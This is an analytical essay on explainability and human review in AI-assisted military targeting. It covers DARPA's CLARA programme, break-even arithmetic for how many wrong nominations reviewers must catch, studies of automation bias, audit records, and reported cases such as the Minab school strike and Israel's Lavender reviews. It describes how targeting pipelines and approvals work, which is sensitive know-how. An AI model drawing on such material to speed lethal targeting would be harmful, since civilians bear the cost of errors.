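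When a rule engine works out what follows from facts recorded in a graph, as it did for Building 12, explainability doesn't reduce accuracy, because the engine derives exactly what the rules allow and a learned model could at best match it. Predicting an unrecorded fact, such as whether two sightings show the same truck, is harder. If analysts have only a noisy table of each sighting's time, place and direction, Rudin's reasoning suggests that a short scoring rule could do about as well as a neural network. If the answer depends on matching a dent in two photographs, the network would probably do better. This extends Rudin's argument to a task she was not discussing, so a force would need to test it on its own graph.

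### Speed, unfamiliar cases and upkeep

A supplier may mean several things by "performance", and they do not move together.

A scorecard runs almost instantly. Finding a good one takes more computing, but Rudin says that software can now find accurate small decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Rule engines slow down when they reason about many uncertain facts together. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives the example of 600 statements that could each be true or false. A complete table of their joint probabilities would need 2^600 entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the software needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440, entries. That makes the calculation practical, but someone has to justify treating the groups as independent. For example,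 a report about a truck and a report about a warehouse belong in the same group if they came from the same informant.

Rule-based and learned systems are harder to compare on unfamiliar cases. A rule that covers only trucks and tanks gives a converted tractor no label, while a learned model will usually give it one, right or wrong. A test that counts every unanswered case as a failure will favour the learned model. In targeting, it may be better to refer the case to a person, if someone has time to review it.

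Upkeep includes keeping the inputs correct, and staff have less to check when a model needs fewer of them. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with about 2 per cent for a form with two entries.

Interpretability can also make upkeep easier, which is the part of Rudin's case that DARPA's chart omits. In New York, her team could show its models to power engineers, whose comments exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. An army could do the same with a targeting model if analysts who knew the area had time to read it and engineers acted on the analysts' comments. Written rules require the upkeep described earlier.

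### A break-even calculation

The next example assumes that explainability reduces accuracy. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are lawful targets. An opaque model finds 180 of them and wrongly nominates 40 others. An interpretable model finds 170 and wrongly nominates 56.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets found | 180 | 170 |
| Lawful targets missed | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong nominations | 40 | 56 |
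| Candidates classified correctly | 94% | 91.4% |

Reviewers then check every nomination. If they catch 25 per cent of the opaque model's errors, they remove ten and 30 remain. For the interpretable model to leave fewer than 30, they have to catch more than 26 of its 56 errors:

1 − (30 / 56) = 0.464

So the interpretable model does better on this measure only if its explanations help reviewers to catch more than 46 per cent of its errors. A gap of 2.6 points in accuracy has become a gap of 21 points in what the reviewers must achieve. The requirement changes with how good they are to begin with:

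| Opaque model's errors that reviewers catch | Errors left | Share of the interpretable model's errors they must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 29% |
| 25% | 30 | 46% |
| 50% | 20 | 64% |
| 75% | 10 | 82% |

The share of wrong nominations that reviewers would need to catch also depends on the gap between the models. If the interpretable model wrongly nominated 44 candidates instead of 56, reviewers would need to catch only 32 per cent of them. On noisy tabular data, where Rudin expects hardly any gap, a small improvement in reviewing would be enough.

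The calculation ignores lawful targets that reviewers reject by mistake. This omission is serious because reviewers can reach any catch rate by rejecting more of everything. If they ignored the explanations and rejected half of the interpretable model's list at random, they would on average catch 28 of its 56 errors, or 50 per cent, which is well above the break-even point. They would also reject 85 of the 170 lawful targets. Anyone who measures the effect of explanations therefore has to report both the share of errors caught and the share of lawful targets rejected.

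Missing a lawful target does not break the law of targeting, but people can die if the target is a launcher that fires on a town the next day. The example doesn't account for this, or for some errors being worse than others. Wrongly nominating 40 apartment blocks would be far worse than wrongly nominating 56 empty sheds.

The comparison also omits review time. If reading an explanation raised the time for each review from one minute to two, one reviewer would need about seven and a half hours for the interpretable model's 226 nominations, compared with under four for the opaque model's 220. A staff with only four hours would have to leave nearly half the nominations unreviewed or skip the explanations, which were the reason for buying the interpretable model.

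Engineers can also adjust the models' thresholds. They could make the interpretable model stricter until it wrongly nominated only 40 candidates, when it might find 150 lawful targets. It would then find 30 fewer lawful targets than the other model but make no more wrong nominations, which many commanders would find easier to accept. A supplier who compares the two models at a single threshold makes this choice for the buyer.

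As with the truck detector, the share of errors in each list depends on the mix of candidates. If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates were lawful targets, the same error rates would make nearly three-quarters of the opaque model's list wrong, and four-fifths of the explainable model's. The break-even point would still be 46 per cent, even though neither system would be fit for use.

### Learned facts and written rules

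A hybrid design is meant to avoid the choice between performance and explainability. Learned models supply facts, as the image classifier did for Building 12, and written rules determine what may follow from them. The force keeps the neural network's accuracy on images, and a lawyer can read every rule.

Errors in such a system accumulate where one part passes its result to the next. Suppose a rule blocks any attack too close to a school bus, and 100 proposed attacks should be blocked. The detector finds the bus in 95 of them. In four of those 95, the software places the bus on the wrong street, outside the distance limit. The rule blocks the other 91, and nine attacks go forward for approval. The rule engine applied the rule correctly to the data it received, and none of the nine traces contains a faulty step.

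Adding conditions makes a block more likely to fail but can make a wrong permission less likely. A block that needs two facts, a bus and a short distance, fails if either is missing. A permission that needs two facts, such as "this is a military truck" and "the enemy is using it", goes wrong only if both are false. If each is false 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, both will be false in one case in 400. If both facts come from the same misread photograph, that could rise to one in 20. A cautious designer would therefore make blocks depend on as few facts as possible, and permissions on several facts from separate sources.

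A longer chain of tasks has more places to fail. Grosof sketches a scenario with seven tasks, from recognising and tracking a target, through complying with the rules of engagement, to choosing a weapon and assigning a second attack. If each task were right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seven would be right in about 81 per cent of cases. People could catch some of the errors along the way.

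The US government is funding research to combine neural networks more closely with symbolic reasoning. DARPA (2023) announced teams for its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which uses this approach to make autonomous systems more trustworthy. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports a newer project at five universities, with $7.5 million from the Defense Department over five years. The researchers plan to test their software on autonomous systems and emergency response.

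### CLARA

The most relevant programme for targeting is CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2026. It is basic research, so it would produce methods and software for other engineers to build on. On the programme's web page, *CLARA*, DARPA describes the usual industry practice as attaching a reasoning component to a language model or other learned model, and considers this a weak safeguard. CLARA aims to build the logic into the learned model itself, in both its training and its use.

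Grosof, who manages the programme, illustrates this with DeepProbLog, existing software that trains a neural network and a set of rules together. In a simple version of the task, the network reads two handwritten digits, the rules add them, and the software compares the total with the correct one. The software then passes any error back through the rules to adjust the network. A targeting model could learn in a similar way from a rule that one truck cannot be in two towns at the same minute. However, the method can reach a correct conclusion from wrong facts. For example, if the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the total is still 8.

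Grosof applies the idea to ROE in a slide on the "kill web", a network of sensors and weapons that can carry out the steps of a kill chain. He wants guardrails inside the models instead of "tacked on outside", such as a rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. Building the rule in might help the system detect buses. But staff can change an outside rule without touching the model, and it still applies after engineers retrain the detector. CLARA is also supposed to let users edit rules, and the teams will have to show that an edit reliably changes the combined system's behavior.

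These are the goals for the research teams:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with an error rate no worse than the state of the art | The same |
| Explanation | Each step expands into no more than about ten parts | The same |
| Types of AI combined | At least one learned and one reasoning | At least two learned and one reasoning |
| Computing time | Manageable growth when the system is in use | Manageable growth in training too |
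| Reliability of the whole | Better than the state of the art | The same |
| Training data | No goal | Less than the state of the art needs |

A fully verifiable system can still be wrong. Grosof defines verifiability as checking outputs automatically by proving them, and a valid proof can rest on a false fact, as it did for Building 12. Mistakes about whether a bus was really there count towards the error rate. If the best existing detector misses 5 per cent of school buses, a CLARA system that also missed 5 per cent could meet both parts of the goal. The goal is still ambitious, because it requires complete proofs without losing accuracy, and the same agency's earlier chart showed performance falling as explainability rose.

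The limit of ten reasons per step is meant to keep each step readable, but it does not limit the length of the whole explanation. Rudin cites research that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, so ten is near the top of what a reader could manage. If a conclusion has ten reasons, and each reason has ten more beneath it, there are 100 reasons at the second level and 1,000 at the third. A lawyer with three minutes could open only a few branches, so the software would need a good way to put the doubtful ones first.

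Applicants asked how such guarantees could work with probabilities. One asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack may include a school bus. DARPA answered in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that the system should supply probabilities along with information about how firm they are, such as upper and lower bounds. That is a reasonable answer for a research programme, and it leaves commanders and their lawyers to decide what probability is high enough. A range of 40 to 90 per cent would at least show them that the evidence is thin, which a single figure of 65 per cent would not.

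Each team can receive up to $2 million for the two phases. The team proposes its own unclassified problem and the existing results to beat, and independent evaluators check its performance. The seven-task targeting scenario is only an illustration, so a team could meet every goal by working on supply schedules or medical advice. Success there would be encouraging for targeting but would not show how well the method works against camouflage or an enemy trying to fool it.

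DARPA (2026) set target dates of 16 June for awards and 22 June for the start of work. On that timetable, the 15-month first phase would end around September 2027 and the programme around June 2028. No awards or results had appeared publicly by late 2026. The closest thing to a result in Grosof's slides is a 2015 pilot in which rules checked compliance with a banking regulation about 1,000 times faster than the existing method, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. That method was essentially manual, so the pilot doesn't show how much better or worse rules perform than a learned model.

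DARPA's earlier programme required its teams to test explanations on users. For CLARA, DARPA told applicants that it did not expect research teams to need approval for human-subjects studies. The teams can therefore meet the explanation goal through the form of their proofs alone, without testing whether the proofs help readers notice an error, such as the bus being on the wrong street.

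## Do explanations help people reject wrong targets?

An explanation is useful in a strike review if the people who read it reject more of the wrong nominations and still keep the right ones. Many studies instead measure whether users trust the system or like its explanations, which is easier. But a reviewer could like a clear explanation even if it wrongly identifies a water tanker as a rocket launcher.

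### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, participants make a judgement, receive a machine's advice, and then keep or change their answer. The experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept and reject both correct and wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and algorithm aversion means doing so because the advice comes from a machine.

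*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts all of an accurate system's advice will score well without having this ability.

A simple way to measure how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice is to subtract the share of wrong advice they accept from the share of correct advice they accept. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of correct nominations and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a gap of 50 points. A reviewer who approves everything has a gap of zero, and one who decides by coin toss has a gap of zero on average. If an explanation raises both shares by ten points, the reviewer approves more often but is no better at spotting mistakes.

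Rejecting the machine's output isn't always the cautious choice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but that the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

### Advice without reasons

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how far people follow a machine's random advice. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that described itself as fallible gave its opinion, participants could change their answer,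 and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group did worse than guessing. If a machine disagrees at random with people who are right 65 per cent of the time, it is right in only 35 per cent of those disagreements, so accepting its answer in those cases is less accurate than tossing a coin.

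People who changed their answers were initially less sure (about 50 out of 100) than those who didn't (about 66). The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1 per cent with a machine that only displayed text.

These effects are large, but participants had no way to check the advice. The symbol had disappeared, the robot gave no reasons, and nobody told them which answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military procedures, and they did not compare it with a version in which the robot explained its advice.

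In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants answered within seconds, then usually received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

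Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more suggestible. The predicted rate of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of these changes were corrections, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more errors. Among participants who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about half of the changes by those with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent of the changes by those with the most.

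Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. Cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets had done much better during practice, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

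The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, but this probably overstates the problem. The figure for cadets is based on 516 trials. Four of the nine versions of each round involved AI advice, so the easier rounds should have produced about 524 trials with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it.

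Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice in this experiment was random either way, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. A supplier's unsupported assurance might influence an officer just as easily.

None of these three studies tested explanations.

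### Tests with military personnel

The closest test of explanations in targeting comes from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

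This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is much weaker evidence that explanations help them reject wrong targets, because neither summary gives effect sizes or reports whether participants rejected wrong nominations more often than right ones. Suppose 20 of 100 nominations are wrong, and explanations raise total approvals from 50 to 60, with the approval rate rising equally for right and wrong nominations. Reviewers would then approve eight more right nominations and two more wrong ones. The abstract also reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, but these may not have led to fewer mistakes.

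Other research with military and intelligence professionals is mixed. In a 2023 monograph from National Intelligence University, experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when the AI's recommendations were more explainable, though they engaged with sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. This is encouraging, but the AI was recommending user interface settings, which is a very different task from choosing a target.

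The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI input had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often distrusted a robot's advice even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A reviewer who discounts all machine advice will reject some wrong nominations, but is just as likely to reject correct ones.

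### Explanations that increase acceptance

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an explanation can improve the main score without helping people spot errors. Participants received AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of input.

| | Recommendation only | With separate advice and explanations |
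|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Gap between the two | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Advice handled correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants mainly became more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall score still rose by five points because most of the advice was right, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that gain.

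The truck detector described earlier flagged 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones. If reviewers accepted its flags at the rates in this experiment, the fuller display would lead them to accept about nine more military vehicles and 17 more civilian ones. At these rates, the fuller display improves the overall score only when more than about 47 per cent of nominations are right. These figures are only illustrative because reviewers might become warier of such an inaccurate detector.

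Written reasons may be especially persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, wrong AI suggestions misled people whether the AI gave only a label or added written reasoning or highlighted text. When it gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong, and people recruited online were wrong on 75.5 per cent.

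Some of the bad results may come from the choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their own work. This is some reason for optimism about trained targeting staff, although they may also be under time pressure.

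### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI performed better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

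Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

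In targeting, this favours explanations that point reviewers to something they can judge for themselves, like the harpoon in the submarine mock-up. An analyst who can't read a dialect gains much less from seeing which word raised a score.

A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), and the improvement was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The analysis was exploratory, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. It also compares people with AI to people without it, and those with AI could improve simply by accepting more advice from a good system.

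In a 2021 retrospective, the managers of DARPA's explainable AI programme reported that users preferred decisions with explanations and that explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong. They also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse. These general lessons came from very different tasks, so targeting staff can't use them to estimate what share of wrong targets people would catch.

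### Minutes per nomination

Reviewers can benefit from an explanation only if they have time to read it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But difficulty depended on both the time limit (seven or ten seconds) and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

Reviewers also have less time for each nomination as software such as Israel's Gospel produces more of them. Suppose five reviewers can each spend six hours a day on reviews, or 1,800 minutes between them. The proof trace for Building 12 is about 100 words and takes half a minute to read at 200 words a minute. It relies on four sources: the targeting system's entry, the ministry's list, the ontology and the patrol's report. Checking each source might take two minutes.

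| Nominations per day | Time for each | What a reviewer can do with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 minutes | Read it and check all four sources, with 27 minutes left |
| 200 | 9 minutes | Read it and check all four sources, with half a minute left |
| 500 | 3.6 minutes | Read it and check one source |
| 1,000 | 1.8 minutes | Read it, without time to check any source |
| 5,400 | 20 seconds | Read two-thirds of it |

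A reviewer with 20 seconds would find out about the clinic but stop before reaching the three-year-old evidence of military use.

The trace is also only part of the review. If questions about civilians, alternatives and the ROE take another 15 minutes, each nomination needs about 24 minutes, and the team can review 75 a day. Reviewing 1,000 a day would take 67 reviewers. Having both an analyst and a lawyer review every nomination would double that number.

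A more accurate system would produce fewer wrong nominations, but reviewers might be less likely to notice them, because checking many sound nominations in a row may make people less alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Changing how people review

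*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Explanations belong to the second group. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically and check independently.

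One option is to show reviewers the evidence and ask for their judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues cite this experiment and suggest trying cognitive forcing for life-or-death decisions, but did not test it.

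Their own results suggest that having people answer before they get advice is not enough. Participants had already answered when the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. They could not look at the evidence again, whereas the cadets in the easier aircraft rounds had a guide to check against and rarely followed wrong advice. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a sensible display would keep the original picture and reports open beside the recommendation.

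The display could also present reasons against a nomination. Evaluative AI, proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, gives people evidence for and against each possibility instead of telling them what to choose. For the truck behind the bakery, it might show "long tubes" in favour of a launcher and "no raised mount" against. A rule engine could add the nearest missing fact, as it did for Building 12. The published summaries of the military experiments described above do not mention testing this kind of display. Showing reasons against a nomination could also make reviewers reject more correct nominations.

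*Adjust for Trust* proposes varying the explanation with the user's trust. Its first experiment gives supporting reasons only when trust is low, on the theory that this will reduce under-reliance more than it increases over-reliance. A targeting system that did this would need a reliable way to measure an officer's trust during a shift, and suppliers could misuse the same technique to increase approvals.

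A simpler option is to make reviewers check the dates of sources. The system could block the review until the reviewer has opened the latest civilian check and entered its date. None of the experiments described here tested this. It might catch an old report, but an automated rule can compare dates faster and more reliably than a person. Reviewers' time is better spent on what the rule can't check, such as whether the report describes the right building.

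Limiting the number of nominations would most clearly give reviewers more time for each one, though none of these experiments tested this measure either. A force could set a daily maximum based on how long a proper review takes, and hold the remaining nominations until someone has time to review them. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany suggest a legal limit that could have a similar effect by allowing strikes assisted by such software only against high-value targets. They propose this to restrain destruction, not to improve reviewing, and Shereshevsky accepts that it would be hard to define a high-value target. Any limit would also delay strikes on some lawful targets, including some that may be about to attack.

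A force could compare these remedies in an exercise by planting known errors among realistic nominations and randomly assigning reviewers to different displays. It would need about 80 wrong nominations per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 25 per cent to the break-even point of 46 per cent calculated earlier. If one nomination in five were wrong, each display would need about 400 nominations. At 24 minutes per nomination, the five-person team would take about 11 working days to compare two displays. A good test would use more than five reviewers, because one careless person could distort the result.

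## Can records show, after a strike, what the system contributed?

In an exercise, the organisers know which nominations are wrong because they planted them. After a real strike, investigators start with a damaged building and have to work out what people and software did in the hours or years before. How much they can reconstruct depends on which records the force saved at the time.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

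Suppose a force attacks Building 12, the fictional building from the earlier example, and the crates inside turn out to hold bottled water. An investigator would need six kinds of record.

| Record | What it might show for Building 12 |
|---|---|
| The facts in the graph at the time of the decision, with their dates | The only current evidence of military use was one drone picture from 30 May |
| The versions of the model and the rules | Version 4 of the classifier, and rules with a 30-day limit |
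| What the screen displayed | "Military store", without the classifier's score of 0.83 |
| What people changed | An analyst renamed the building "ammunition depot" |
| The time each person spent | The commander approved the strike 70 seconds after opening the file |
| The reason for approval | "Valid military target" |

If the database keeps only its latest version, a later correction can mislead the investigator. If an analyst removes the false report a week after the strike, the database will contain no evidence that the building had a military use, and the commander will appear to have attacked it without any.

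An event log records what happened and when. For Building 12, it would show when the classifier added its report and when the commander approved the strike. It would not show why the rules allowed the nomination or why the classifier misclassified water as ammunition.

The investigator can explain the rules' part by rerunning them on the saved facts. If the investigator then removes the classifier's report and reruns the rules, rule 5 refers the building to a person, so without the classifier's mistake the rules would have stopped the nomination. This comparison is about as close as records can come to measuring what a system contributed. It doesn't prove that the mistake caused the strike, because a commander might have approved the building even after a referral.

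Engineers need the original picture and a working copy of version 4 to study the mistake. A language model is harder to rerun because its answers vary and the supplier may have withdrawn the version used. The force should therefore save the full request, the documents the model retrieved and its reply.

Nobody can replay a commander's decision after a strike. If the review lasted 70 seconds, the commander had little time to check the sources, but even a ten-minute review doesn't show that anyone read them. Commanders should record on the form which facts they relied on, because "valid military target" is a conclusion. Devitt (2022), of the University of Queensland, proposes adding questions about responsibility to an established interview method for studying difficult decisions. Interviewers would have to ask these questions soon after the strike, before learning the outcome changes how people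 remember their reasoning.

Storing the records is unlikely to be difficult. If each nomination needed 100 megabytes, 1,000 nominations a day would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the records from later editing takes more care. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match.

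Armed forces don't always keep even a basic record of whether a strike involved AI. The opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the US department was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians and reportedly involved AI. The department said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a US attack hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

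Reports differ on how many people died. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports 157 dead whom the group identified by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165. Iranian state media, cited by Lyngaas, reported that at least 168 children were killed. The Airwars figure is the easiest to check because each death has a name, but it leaves out anyone the group could not identify.

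The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside US Central Command, which had carried out the strike. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, the general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. Bloomberg reported in October that defence officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times). Officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

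Public knowledge of the findings therefore depends on unnamed officials. The main source is a Bloomberg investigation from September, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. Many outlets have retold it, but their reports don't independently confirm it.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, the main US targeting database had for years listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite pictures showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field and children's markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years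 without updating the main entry.

The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But imagery that old would date from around 2019, when the commercial pictures already showed a football field. The officials may have used an older picture than reported, or one in which the changes were hard to see. A saved copy of the picture, with its date, would settle the question.

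Time and staffing also contributed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site beforehand. Those teams had lost staff to cuts.

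The published accounts consistently describe outdated data as a factor in the strike. They also suggest that the force had better information but did not connect it to the targeting process. A proof trace would not have revealed the 2019 note, because a rule engine can only use facts in its own graph. The trace could have shown how old the military listing was, and a rule like the 30-day limit for Building 12 would have sent the case to a person.

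The Pentagon may already have had something similar. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it. The investigator would need to know whether an alert appeared for this site, who dismissed it, and whether that person was following an order to dismiss all such alerts.

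### What role AI has been shown to have

Central Command has confirmed that it used AI in the campaign, but nobody has publicly shown that AI selected the school. The database already listed the site as a military facility, and Zee News' account of the analyst's warning says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats the claim that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that disputed claim is true, it doesn't show that the school was one of those targets.

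In March, former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame for the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was fixed and already listed. Military Times summarises the same sources as blaming outdated data that people had maintained and fed into Maven.

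Bloomberg later described a different role for AI. Officials said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

The two accounts are compatible, because people can maintain a database badly and also assume that software will catch their mistakes. But over-reliance is a claim about what staff believed, and the experiments on automation bias cannot establish what happened in this case. Investigators would need interviews, training material and a record of which checks the screen showed as completed by Maven. Without them, the evidence shows that unnamed officials blame over-reliance on AI, among other causes, but does not show that AI caused the strike.

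Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such checks were probably technically possible earlier, but they might not have caught this error because the 2019 note was in a separate system.

### Approval in Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems

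The main uncertainty at Minab is about data, while in the reporting on Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, it is about how much of a check human approval provided.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited unnamed intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls such reviews "rubber-stamping". The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

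Sources familiar with the military's use of AI told The Jerusalem Post in December 2023 that human approval was still a critical part of the process. That claim and +972's could both be true, because a force can require approval for every target and still allow only 20 seconds for it. Records of review times would help test both claims. The military could publish the median review time and the share of nominations that analysts rejected, without naming a target or a source.

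The same month, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) filed a freedom of information request asking how far the military could rely on the Gospel, how the military judged whether information was reliable and current, and what biases might lead the system to misidentify targets. ACRI also asked the military's chief legal officer to examine whether such reliance was compatible with Israeli and international law. It argued that attacking on the basis of AI-generated intelligence that nobody can explain undermines Israel's legal obligations.

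The military declined to comment at the time. The Jerusalem Post noted that defence agencies often delay such requests or claim the information is classified. It expected ACRI to petition Israel's High Court if the answer was unsatisfactory. Human Rights Watch has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and points out that only some of them use AI. An outside investigator may therefore not know which kind of explanation to ask for.

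### Auditing a system that works by statistics

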